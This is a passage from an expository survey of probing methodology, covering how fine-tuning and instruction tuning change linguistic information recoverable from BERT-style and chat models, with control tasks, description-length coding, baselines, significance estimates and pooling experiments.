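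The size of the loss can also depend on the fine-tuning task. In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately on ten tasks. Each task was to judge whether an English sentence was written by a native speaker of Italian or of one other language, which differed between tasks. They used the CLS vector to predict 68 features of a sentence, such as its length or the depth of its parse tree. Predictions worsened most in the upper layers, and the losses were largest for Spanish, whose speakers are the hardest to distinguish from Italian speakers. In the last layer, the correlation between predicted and actual vocabulary variety fell by 0.20 after training on Spanish and by 0.075 after training on Korean. Many of the individual changes were not statistically significant.

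Miaschi and colleagues suggest that BERT stores information about the task at the expense of general linguistic knowledge, and that it needs more task information to separate similar languages. Each language pair had the same number of essays, so the amount of data is not an obvious alternative explanation. But a harder task could also change the weights more. The probes used only the CLS vector, so the word vectors may still encode information that the CLS vector lost.

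### The last layer and the best layer

Whether a model seems to have forgotten something can depend entirely on which layer is probed. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on MNLI and measured description length at every layer. They report the results as compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels without using the model, divided by the number needed with a probe that reads the model's vectors. Higher compression means that the property is easier to read. The table shows their figures for two of the models before and after fine-tuning. The best layer is the one with the highest compression, and it may change after fine-tuning.

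| Property | BERT, last layer | BERT, best layer | XLNet, last layer | XLNet, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 11.06 → 9.76 | 15.25 → 13.81 | 7.26 → 3.08 | 14.13 → 13.54 |
| Named entities | 15.64 → 13.60 | 16.87 → 15.58 | 10.84 → 5.38 | 15.46 → 15.91 |
| Semantic roles | 11.46 → 10.58 | 13.94 → 13.30 | 8.40 → 4.60 | 13.32 → 13.39 |
| Coreference | 4.09 → 3.67 | 4.58 → 4.18 | 2.82 → 2.01 | 3.97 → 4.07 |

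Fayyaz and colleagues describe XLNet as forgetting much more than BERT, which fits the last-layer results, but XLNet lost less when each model is judged by its best layer. BERT's best compression fell by about 5 to 9 percent on all four properties, while XLNet's fell by 4 percent on dependencies and rose slightly on the other three. In XLNet, named entities became easier to read in every layer from 4 to 9 and harder to read in layers 10 to 12. This is better evidence of relocation than the neuron ranking because the middle layers improved, but it doesn't prove that they gained the same information the top layers lost.

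The difference between layers probably also explains most of the disagreement between Merchant and colleagues and Durrani and colleagues. Merchant and colleagues report that they followed the standard edge probing procedure, which Fayyaz and colleagues describe as combining vectors from all layers. Unlike a probe confined to layer 12, this kind of probe can use the lower layers when the upper ones become uninformative.

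The choice of model explains more of the difference between these results. Merchant and colleagues studied only BERT, which was also the model that changed least in the experiments of Durrani and colleagues. The studies also probed different properties. A word alone is often enough to determine its part of speech, so even the lowest layers encode part of speech fairly well. A model needs several layers to work out a whole sentence's structure, so if the upper layers lose information about it, the lower layers are less able to supply it. This applies to the sentence-level properties that Miaschi and colleagues studied and to the disturbed word orders in the work of Mosbach and colleagues.

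### Base models and their chat versions

Researchers still use the design of these encoder studies, though the findings about the models themselves are now mostly of historical interest. Developers of current chat models usually start with a base model, which only continues text, and use instruction tuning to train it to respond to requests. Many publish both versions, so researchers can compare them without fine-tuning a model themselves.

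He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B. They used minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one respect and only one is acceptable. Some pairs test grammar ("Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter") and others test meaning ("Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks"). At each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable from the vector of the last token. They lowered the scores wherever a probe also succeeded with random vectors.

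The probes scored nearly the same on the base and chat versions at every layer, for both grammar and meaning. But when He and colleagues asked the models which of two sentences was better English, the chat versions did significantly better than the base versions, though not on questions of meaning. He and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves performance without much changing competence, much as Laubrock found for judgments of truth. On syntax, for example, performance was far below competence, with the probes averaging about 97 percent and the models' answers 56.1 percent.

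A syntax score of 97 percent leaves little room for instruction tuning to improve it, so the lack of a gain is not very informative. The lack of a loss is more informative, and the meaning scores had much more room to improve. A stronger objection is that averages over dozens of grammatical phenomena can hide gains on some and losses on others.

The results may also depend on the input, since the probes use plain sentences rather than chat messages. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and finds that their activations are similar in all layers on web text but differ in the later layers on instructions. Merchant and colleagues saw the same contrast in BERT. So a chat model might lose some linguistic information when it processes a request, even if probes on isolated sentences detect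 no loss.

Still, instruction tuning alters representations a great deal. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on more than 60 datasets together and other copies, the specialists, on one dataset each. They measured how similar the first copy's representations were to those of each specialist, rather than probing them. From layer 10 of 32 onwards, the first copy was much more similar to the specialists than the untuned model was. In earlier layers, it was often less similar than the untuned model, which the researchers interpret as a sign of general representations that all the tasks share. He and colleagues studied a different tuned version of the same base model, so the comparison is loose, but tuning seems able to reorganize more than half of a network's layers while probes still recover grammar about as well as before.

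Chat models may keep this information because they still have to write grammatical text, whereas a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 only has to produce one of two labels.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, including six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, for inflection (a word's number, tense and so on). In English, linear probes scored about 90 to 100 percent at every depth. The main graphs average base and tuned versions together, which could hide a small difference between them, but not a large drop like XLNet's.

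By contrast, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found clear drops in probing accuracy in most of the pairs they tested. They studied control, the rule that determines who will leave in "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and "John promised Mary to leave" (John). A linear probe had to choose between the two people from the vectors for their names and for the second verb. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer.

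| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change, in sentences out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 93.8% | 83.3% | −5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.6% | 95.8% | about −1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.2% | 62.5% | −9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.8% | 75.0% | −10 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 60.4% | 66.7% | +3 |

The test has only 48 sentences, in English, Chinese and German, and changing the probe's random seed could shift the result by about three sentences. Each probe was trained on 47 sentences, far fewer than the thousand or more numbers in each vector, which makes its accuracy unreliable. Lu and colleagues trained every probe for 100 passes without normalizing the vectors, so a change in the vectors' scale could also affect the result.

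When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on verbs they had not been trained on, the probes for the Qwen3-0.6B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma pairs did much worse on sentences of the "promised" type. These probes had apparently learned which verbs go with which answer rather than the relation of control itself. In those models, a lower score after tuning may mean only that the vectors contain less information about the main verb.

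The two Llama drops are large enough to take seriously. He and colleagues' results do not rule them out, because judging whether a sentence is acceptable differs from working out who will leave, and their models were at least twice as large. But 48 sentences are too few to establish that instruction tuning damages knowledge of control.

### Causes that the comparisons do not separate

The parsing model was fine-tuned differently from Merchant and colleagues' MNLI model in several ways. It learned from different labels, went through its data 20 times instead of the usual few, and had an output layer that read every word's vector instead of only the CLS vector. Edge probes also read word vectors. So the 4.35-point gain on phrases could reflect what the model learned from the labels, the fact that training acted directly on the vectors that the probes later read, or both.

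Durrani and colleagues face a similar problem in explaining why some tasks preserve linguistic information better than others. In their experiments, the upper layers kept this information after fine-tuning on MRPC (recognizing paraphrases), RTE (entailment) and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are), but lost it after SST-2, QNLI and MNLI. They infer that linguistic knowledge is more important for the first three. That seems odd, since RTE and MNLI both test entailment. The first three also have far fewer training examples in GLUE, between 2,500 and 7,000 each, compared with at least 67,000 for each of the others. Less training could preserve linguistic information in the upper layers regardless of what the task requires.

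Researchers have even less control with published chat models, because they did not choose the tuning data or the length of training and often don't know either. Comparing more pairs would show how common losses are, but not what causes them. Finding the cause requires changing one part of the set-up at a time, as Mosbach and colleagues did with pooling and a later study did with the amount of training data.

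## Calibrating the probe: random labels, baselines and chance variation

Before looking for the cause of a change in probing accuracy, a researcher needs to know whether the change is larger than chance variation would produce and what kind of information it reflects. Several standard checks can help, but most are meant for judging a single score, and some cancel out when one score is subtracted from another.

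### Random labels for words

A probe can do well on part of speech by recognizing each word and recalling the tag it usually had in the training data. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so "love" might always be a preposition. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying the word a vector belongs to and memorizing its tag, so it has to guess when a word was not in its training data.

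A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On the first context layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The scores on the real tags alone don't show that the network could have memorized nearly everything. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6 percent, but lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

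Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. These are the linear probe's results for both context layers of ELMo and for an untrained layer that reads ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

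The probe is 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity to predict part of speech and that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

That explanation holds only if control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) confirmed this in *Probing via Prompting* by replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones. A linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 48.75 to 35.76 percent, and a neural network probe's fell from 69.58 to 45.71 percent. So when the same kind of probe is used before and after fine-tuning, a real change in control accuracy reflects a change in how easily the probe can identify words from the vectors.

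### When accuracy and selectivity disagree

For a comparison of two scores, the definition of selectivity gives

change in selectivity = change in accuracy − change in control accuracy

Suppose that fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the real tags from 95 to 92 percent and control accuracy from 70 to 65 percent. Selectivity, the difference between the two, then rises from 25 to 27 points, so whether fine-tuning seems to have caused a loss or a gain depends on whether we use accuracy or selectivity.

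Accuracy may have dropped by 3 points because fine-tuning made words harder to identify, so that the probe now mislabels some words it used to recognize, while information about context is intact. Or the probe may have hardly relied on word identity for the real task, since 70 percent accuracy on random tags does not mean that 70 of the original 95 points came from memorization. In that case, the whole drop could reflect a loss of information about context. Selectivity rises by 2 points in both cases, so the increase doesn't show which explanation is right.

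New errors on words that can have only one tag point to a loss of information about word identity, whereas new errors on words that can have several, such as "blind", point to a loss of information about context. Conditional probing with word identity as the baseline could also help separate the two.

In practice, the two measures may often agree. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia models at 19 points during pre-training. Control scores hardly changed, so for part of speech and several other properties, the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the accuracy curve, shifted vertically. For a word's depth in the parse tree, selectivity rose steadily but stayed negative, because word identity was easier to read than depth. Fine-tuning could behave differently, since a model that only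 has to classify sentences needs to retain less information about individual words. Wang and colleagues also warn that nobody has independently validated the assumption that changes in probing scores track what a model acquires.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues against using selectivity to choose probes. Knowing a language includes memorizing its words, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at memorizing. Selectivity also penalizes probes for capacity they may need. When Hewitt and Liang had probes find the word that each word depends on, a bilinear probe (a simple one that compares two vectors) scored 89.0 percent with a selectivity of 6.6, while a network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent with a selectivity of −0.7. Choosing the more selective probe would miss syntactic information that the vectors contain, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a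 researcher might prefer the network.

This is a good argument against choosing probes by selectivity alone. It matters less in a before-and-after comparison, where researchers can use any probe and report its accuracy on the real labels and on the random labels separately, without subtracting one from the other.

Control tasks are harder to apply to whole sentences. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that they don't suit tasks whose labels have no link to particular words. Shuffling the labels at random is always possible, but it usually gives about the same score for every model. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes with shuffled labels scored 33.2 to 33.7 percent on a three-way task for the base version of OLMo-2-1B and three further-trained versions. Real accuracy rose from 75 percent in the base model to as much as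 78, and subtracting the same third from each score doesn't change that rise. Shuffling can expose mistakes such as test examples leaking into the training data, but it does little to detect shortcuts.

A better control tests for the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well by inferring only the position of a hidden state, so one control gave each position a fixed random label and another shuffled the real labels within each position.

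### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, they proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels uncompressed. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
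2. Alice and Bob separately train the same probe, from the same random seed, on all the labels sent so far. Since they end up with identical probes, Alice never has to send the probe's weights.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with blocks that roughly double in size, until Bob has all the labels.

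The total number of bits is the code length. It is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples.

Suppose there are 100,000 sentences with two possible labels. Before fine-tuning, a probe learns nothing from fewer than 800 examples, so each of the first 800 labels takes 1 bit to encode. With 800 or more examples, it predicts well enough that each further label takes 0.2 bits (roughly the length when a probe assigns its predictions 97 percent probability and is right 97 percent of the time). The code length is 800 + 0.2 × 99,200 = 20,640 bits. After fine-tuning, the probe needs 12,500 examples to reach the same quality, so the code length is 12,500 + 0.2 × 87,500 = 30,000 bits. Final accuracy is the same, but the code is 45 percent longer.

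Voita and Titov also show how to separate the effort of learning from the probe's final quality. The fully trained probe would need 0.2 × 100,000 = 20,000 bits for all the labels, and any bits above that measure the effort of learning. In the example, this excess rises from 640 to 10,000 bits and accounts for the entire change in the total.

A neural network probe predicted part of speech with 97.5 percent accuracy from ELMo's first context layer and 97.3 percent from its second. The code lengths differed more, at 96,000 bits for the first layer and 115,000 for the second. With a different random seed for the probe, the second layer gave the higher accuracy, 97.48 to 97.38 percent, but the ranking by code length was the same for all five seeds. On the word vectors below these layers, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, 96.3 to 93.7 percent, but the code length was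 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones.

Code length can reflect a change that accuracy does not, which is a reason to take the compression figures of Fayyaz and colleagues seriously. But like accuracy, code length measures only how readable a property is, and a change in the vectors' scale could also lengthen the code by slowing the probe's training.

### Untrained models and plain text

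A probe's accuracy on an untrained network is a baseline that shows how well the probe can do without anything the model learned. Subtracting the same baseline from the scores before and after fine-tuning doesn't change the difference between them, but the baseline helps us judge how large that difference is. Voita and Titov compared ELMo's first layer with a version whose context layers had random weights. Training raised accuracy from 95.7 to 97.8 percent on part of speech and from 77.6 to 86.4 percent on phrases. A one-point fall after fine-tuning would cancel nearly half of the gain from training for part of speech, but only about a ninth of it for phrases.

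The baseline also helps to interpret the very large losses that Durrani and colleagues found in XLNet's upper layers. Merchant and colleagues probed a randomly initialized BERT, and it still scored about 84 on part of speech. If an untrained XLNet is at all similar, the fine-tuned layers lost what they had learned in pre-training and also stopped passing on information about individual words that even random layers preserve.

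*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a significance test. (The title refers to a study in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish.) The researchers probed BERT and 100 randomly initialized copies, then calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as BERT) / 101

On the sentiment of movie reviews, every layer of BERT did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. On part of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. According to the paper, this does not mean that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the word vectors. For fine-tuning, a more relevant comparison would be with copies of the same pre-trained model, fine-tuned for equally long on shuffled labels.

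A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses the words of a prompt but not the model's vectors. Tsatsos trained one on TF-IDF scores, which count how often a word or string of characters occurs in a prompt and give more weight to rare ones. On test prompts in which harmless requests also contained alarming words, probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On a second set, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, so some of the probes detected little beyond what was obvious from the wording.

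This baseline cancels out too, because fine-tuning doesn't change the test sentences. It is most useful for choosing a task. In bigram shift, for example, swapping two adjacent words leaves the word counts the same, so a classifier that counts only single words can't do better than chance. A classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words might, because a swap often produces an unusual pair.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

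Comparing linear and nonlinear probes can help explain a change in accuracy, provided that the experimenter trains both kinds before and after fine-tuning. If only the linear probe gets worse, the information is still there in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Hewitt and Liang's results for the two layers of ELMo are a mixed case. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, the bilinear probe scored 5.2 points lower on the second layer than on the first, but the network with one hidden layer scored only 3.0 points lower. So roughly two fifths of the apparent loss came from the limits of the simpler probe.

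If both probes get worse, the information may still be there, because a network with one hidden layer might also be too simple, or it might overfit. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which tested small models on artificial sequence tasks, a network scored 0.525 where a linear probe scored 0.560, though the network can represent everything the linear probe can. A nonlinear probe's success is therefore better evidence than its failure. But a powerful probe may succeed by performing computations that the model's own later layers can't.

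### How large a change could be chance?

Suppose that a probe is right on about 83 percent of 10,000 test sentences, the size of the test sets from Conneau and colleagues. The standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 10,000) = 0.0038, or 0.38 points

The standard error of the difference between two such accuracies, measured on independent samples, is √2 times that of a single accuracy, or 0.53 points. About 95 percent of chance differences would be smaller than 1.04 points.

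Researchers normally use the same test sentences before and after fine-tuning, which makes the comparison more precise. Only sentences that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If 350 of 10,000 sentences go from right to wrong and 250 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 1 point, with a standard error of about √600 / 10,000, or 0.24 points. The fall is then about four standard errors, but it would be fewer than two if the samples were wrongly treated as independent. Few papers report these counts, so readers often can't do this calculation.

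The standard error covers only the choice of test sentences. Besides the variation of 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, Merchant and colleagues report 0.5 points between probing runs and 1.0 between pre-training runs. If we treat these as independent standard deviations, a comparison of one probe before fine-tuning with one probe after it has a standard deviation of

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.24²) ≈ 1.0 points

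A single 1-point fall in accuracy is unremarkable when fine-tuning and probe training also vary, even though it is four standard errors when only the test sentences vary. A larger test set would barely reduce the standard deviation of the measured change, but averaging over five fine-tuning runs, with five probes on the original model and one on each fine-tuned model, would reduce it to about 0.5 points.

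The sources of chance variation that a study must account for depend on its claim. To show that one particular fine-tuned model has become harder to probe, it is enough to vary the probe's seed and account for the choice of test sentences. A claim about what fine-tuning on CoLA does to BERT requires several fine-tuning runs. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning cancels out its starting score, but fine-tuning could still affect another pre-trained model differently. A claim about models like BERT therefore requires testing several of them.

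The small study of control by Lu and colleagues shows why it's necessary to check both variation across probe seeds and sampling error from the test sentences. Across three probe seeds, accuracy for Gemma-4 E4B ranged from 47.9 to 62.5 percent before instruction tuning and from 60.4 to 72.9 percent after it. The ranges overlap, so the apparent gain could easily be chance. For Llama-3.2-1B, changing the seed moved accuracy by only 2 points before tuning and not at all after it, so seed variation can't explain the 20-point drop. But with so few test sentences, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points if the samples are independent, so the drop is only a little more than two standard errors.

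Cross-validation, which tests a probe on each part of the data in turn, can make results look more certain than they are. Tsatsos points out that any two of his eight probes shared six of their seven groups of training prompts, so the eight results were not independent and the confidence intervals were too narrow. Results can also be stable on one dataset and unstable on another. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the standard deviation of probes' AUC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but about 0.20 for two models when the probes were tested on a different dataset.

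Testing many layers and properties also makes it likely that some changes will look significant by chance. With 12 layers and 10 properties, a researcher testing at the 5 percent level should expect about six false positives among the 120 comparisons if fine-tuning has no effect. Reporting only the best layer doesn't solve this, because the highest of 12 noisy scores tends to be too high. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids that bias.

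## Experiments that vary pooling, attention and length of training

If a change in probing accuracy is too large to be chance, researchers can look for its cause by altering one part of the set-up and checking whether the effect remains. Mosbach and colleagues varied the pooling rule, and Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, varied the amount of fine-tuning. Pooling explains most of the gains, but the losses are harder to explain.

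### Two pooling rules

Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer) separately on CoLA, SST-2, SQuAD and RTE. For every task except SQuAD, the model classified its input from the CLS vector, or from the vector of the equivalent first token in RoBERTa. The researchers then trained logistic regression probes at every layer, once with CLS pooling and once with mean pooling. The table shows the change in accuracy on bigram shift, in points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

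| Fine-tuned on | BERT, CLS | BERT, mean | RoBERTa, CLS | RoBERTa, mean | ALBERT, CLS | ALBERT, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +4.73 | +1.45 | +5.35 | +1.74 | +3.39 | +0.66 |
| RTE | −0.39 | −0.31 | +0.44 | −1.32 | −0.43 | −0.82 |
| SST-2 | −4.63 | −3.24 | −7.22 | −4.87 | −5.15 | −2.73 |
| SQuAD | −1.50 | −1.66 | −4.33 | −3.09 | −3.46 | −3.11 |

In layers 0 to 6, no average changed by more than 2.5 points.

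Fine-tuning on CoLA improved all three models' scores on word-order probes with CLS pooling, but at least two thirds of the gain disappeared with mean pooling. Mean pooling also gave better scores than CLS pooling before any fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned CLS vectors rarely beat the average of the original vectors. So most of what the probe gained was already in the pre-trained model's word vectors, and fine-tuning brought it into the CLS vector.

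RoBERTa's probing accuracy on coordination inversion also changed differently depending on pooling. After fine-tuning on RTE, it rose by 3.27 points with CLS pooling and fell by 0.48 with mean pooling. RoBERTa had no sentence-level task in pre-training, so pre-training did little to train its first token to summarize the sentence. Before fine-tuning, its CLS probes were much less accurate on coordination inversion than those of the other two models.

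The fourth premise, the inference from one vector to the whole model, fails here. The CLS vector became more informative during fine-tuning, but the model already contained the information.

With mean pooling, the three models still gain 0.66 to 1.74 points. Mosbach and colleagues don't report repeated runs for the probing scores, and gains this size could be chance in any one model, though it is suggestive that all three are positive. Even if the gains are real, they may not come from the word vectors. The average includes the CLS vector, so a strong new signal there could still reach the probe, though diluted. Leaving CLS out of the average would show whether the gains come from the word vectors.

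Switching to mean pooling removes only 30 to 47 percent of the loss after SST-2, compared with 67 to 81 percent of the gain after CoLA. BERT's loss after SQuAD is slightly larger with mean pooling. On the other two probing tasks, RoBERTa's losses after SST-2 are also larger with mean pooling: 3.83 points instead of 0.63 on coordination inversion, and 3.61 instead of 2.40 on odd man out. This is probably because its CLS vector held less of the relevant information before fine-tuning. Much of the loss remains when the probe uses the average of all the vectors, which suggests that the losses don't come only from the CLS vector being put to a new use.

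That still doesn't show that the model forgot anything. A swap affects two neighbouring words, and their vectors might encode it even if a linear probe can't find it in the average. Mosbach (2023) says in his doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models*, that the negative effects are hard to interpret for a similar reason, since the information may be gone or may just no longer be linearly separable.

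A model fine-tuned on SST-2 uses only the CLS vector from its last layer, so the other vectors there don't affect its output. Fine-tuning still changes them, because all positions share the same weights and the layers below have changed. If they come to encode sentiment instead of word order, it would be misleading to say this happened because the task needed the space.

### What the first token attends to

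How does the CLS vector become more informative? Mosbach and colleagues suggest that the first token learns to draw on more of the sentence. A layer has several attention heads, and in each one a token divides its attention among all the tokens, in shares that add up to one. Entropy measures how evenly it does so:

Hⱼ = −Σᵢ aⱼ(xᵢ) log aⱼ(xᵢ)

Here aⱼ(xᵢ) is the share that the token at position j gives to token xᵢ, and the first token is position 0. If all the attention goes to one token, the entropy is 0. If it is spread equally over ten tokens, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3. (The formula printed in the 2020 paper lacks the minus sign, which would make broad attention score lowest. The thesis includes it.)

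To test the idea, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA with a classifier that read either the first token or the average of all tokens. With the first-token classifier, the first token's entropy on bigram-shift sentences rose considerably in the last three layers. With the averaging classifier, it changed little and fell in the last layer.

Attention can change while its entropy stays the same. For example, a head that gives 90 percent of its attention to one word and 10 percent to another has the same entropy if it swaps the two shares. The researchers therefore also used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much attention has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The largest changes were again in layers 11 and 12 with the first-token classifier.

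This comparison is well designed because the model, data and task were the same. It shows that having to classify from one vector changes what that vector attends to. It is less clear that broader attention causes the gain in probing accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues ran the test only on RoBERTa. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that, before fine-tuning, the attention from BERT's CLS token already has an entropy of 3.89 in the last layer, equivalent to equal attention to 49 tokens. BERT therefore had much less room to broaden its attention in that layer, yet its probing accuracy rose nearly as much as RoBERTa's.

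Entropy also doesn't measure where the attention goes. According to *The heads hypothesis* (2021), the final layers of BERT pay less attention to the separator token at the end of the input after fine-tuning. Shifting attention away from a punctuation-like token may well help the CLS vector, but it could raise the entropy whether or not the attention goes to useful tokens.

Attention is not an independent cause either, because a head computes its attention shares from the token vectors, and the shares can change because the vectors changed. *DeformAr* (2025), a study of models that recognize names in Arabic and English, found that attention patterns shifted significantly in fine-tuning while the weights that compute them stayed relatively stable. A more direct test would run the fine-tuned model with the pre-trained model's attention shares and probe it again. If the CLS gain disappeared,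 attention would be responsible for it. Some later work, such as *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), measures how much each head's attention changes separately from which components matter for the output.

### Pooling in left-to-right models

The CLS problem does not carry over directly to current chat models. In a left-to-right model, the first token's vector is the same for every sentence that starts with that token, so the nearest equivalent of CLS is the last token. Pre-training already uses the last token's vector to predict the next word, which is a more demanding task than BERT's CLS token was trained on. I therefore expect fine-tuning to produce smaller artificial gains at the last token.

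The choice of pooling rule still matters. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 rules for such models, including an average over content words only and an average weighted by attention.

Two other papers show how pooling can distort a comparison. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) compares two encoders with different pre-training objectives and finds that attention pooling exaggerates their differences more than any other pooling rule. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted to last-token vectors did worse when the researchers applied it to every token and kept the highest score. They note that this shows only that the direction doesn't transfer to other positions, and that one fitted to all positions might do better. Mosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each pooling rule.

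### Putting the original layers back

Mosbach and colleagues tested how well BERT and RoBERTa could still predict hidden words after fine-tuning, to find out how much the models had changed as a whole. They fine-tuned each model five times on each task, reattached the original word-prediction layer, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

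Perplexity rose after fine-tuning on both CoLA and SST-2, and it rose more after SST-2, which also lowered probing accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that SST-2 changes the representations more. They may be right, but one pass through SST-2 involves about eight times as many updates as one pass through CoLA. The reattached layer is also in effect a probe trained before fine-tuning and reused afterwards, so higher perplexity is evidence that the representations changed, but not that linguistic knowledge was lost.

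In the more informative second half of the experiment, the researchers replaced fine-tuned layers with the original ones, starting from the top, and measured perplexity again. The increase in perplexity came from the last layers for both CoLA and SST-2. So the original upper layers can still use the vectors that the lower fine-tuned layers produce, without any retraining. This is a stricter test than a retrained probe, and the lower layers pass it, at least for the information that word prediction requires.

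Mosbach's thesis repeats the test on a larger BERT fine-tuned on RTE, comparing three successful runs with three that failed. The failed runs learned nothing. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the value expected from guessing between two labels, and they were no more accurate than a classifier that always picks the more common label. Yet their perplexity rose far more than that of the successful runs. In both groups the damage was in the upper layers, often about 10 of the 24. A model can therefore lose much of its ability to predict words without learning a new task, which counts against the idea that losses generally occur because knowledge of the new task displaces older knowledge.

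### Acceptability as a stand-in for word order

The gains after CoLA may have another explanation. Swapping two adjacent words usually makes a sentence unacceptable, so a probe for bigram shift could improve by using the fine-tuned model's prediction of whether the sentence is acceptable, even if the model represents word order no better than before.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, but there is evidence for both of its assumptions. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words in sentences that CoLA models had classified correctly. The models then gave the original label only 50.69 percent of the time. Half of the original labels were "unacceptable", so the models must have rejected nearly all the shuffled sentences. Shuffling blocks of three words, which preserves more of the order but still disturbs it more than a single swap does, raised the figure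 only to 56.36 percent.

The signals for acceptability and disturbed word order also overlap in models that were not fine-tuned on CoLA. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on six base models to detect specific grammatical errors, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. The same probes distinguished intact sentences from ones with inserted, deleted or shuffled words, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. Probes trained on the disturbed sentences reached an AUC of only about 0.75 to 0.82 on CoLA. A signal for grammatical errors thus seems to be almost enough to detect crude disturbances, but not the reverse.

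A shortcut based on vocabulary is much less plausible. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) found that GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, does no better on bigram shift than random vectors.

One could object that an acceptability verdict is itself linguistic knowledge. It is, but then the rise in accuracy shows that the model learned to make a judgment about the whole sentence, which is a different claim from saying that it learned more about word order. Three tests could tell these apart:

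- Add the CoLA classifier's output, a single number, to the pre-trained vector and train a new probe on the two together. If this probe does as well as one trained on the fine-tuned vector, the verdict is enough to explain the gain.
- Train a probe to find which two words were swapped. A verdict on the whole sentence does not contain that information, so an improvement would have to come from something else.
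- Take the ordinary bigram-shift probes and apply them to sentences with normal word order but a different error, such as "The keys is on the table". If the probe labels more of these as swapped after CoLA fine-tuning than before, it is probably reading the verdict.

The first test is closely related to the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, with the verdict as the baseline. It would also be useful to know how much the fine-tuned vector adds to the verdict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) suggests dividing such a gain by the headroom, which is the difference between the baseline score and the best achievable score. Two extra points mean more when the headroom is five points than when it is twenty.

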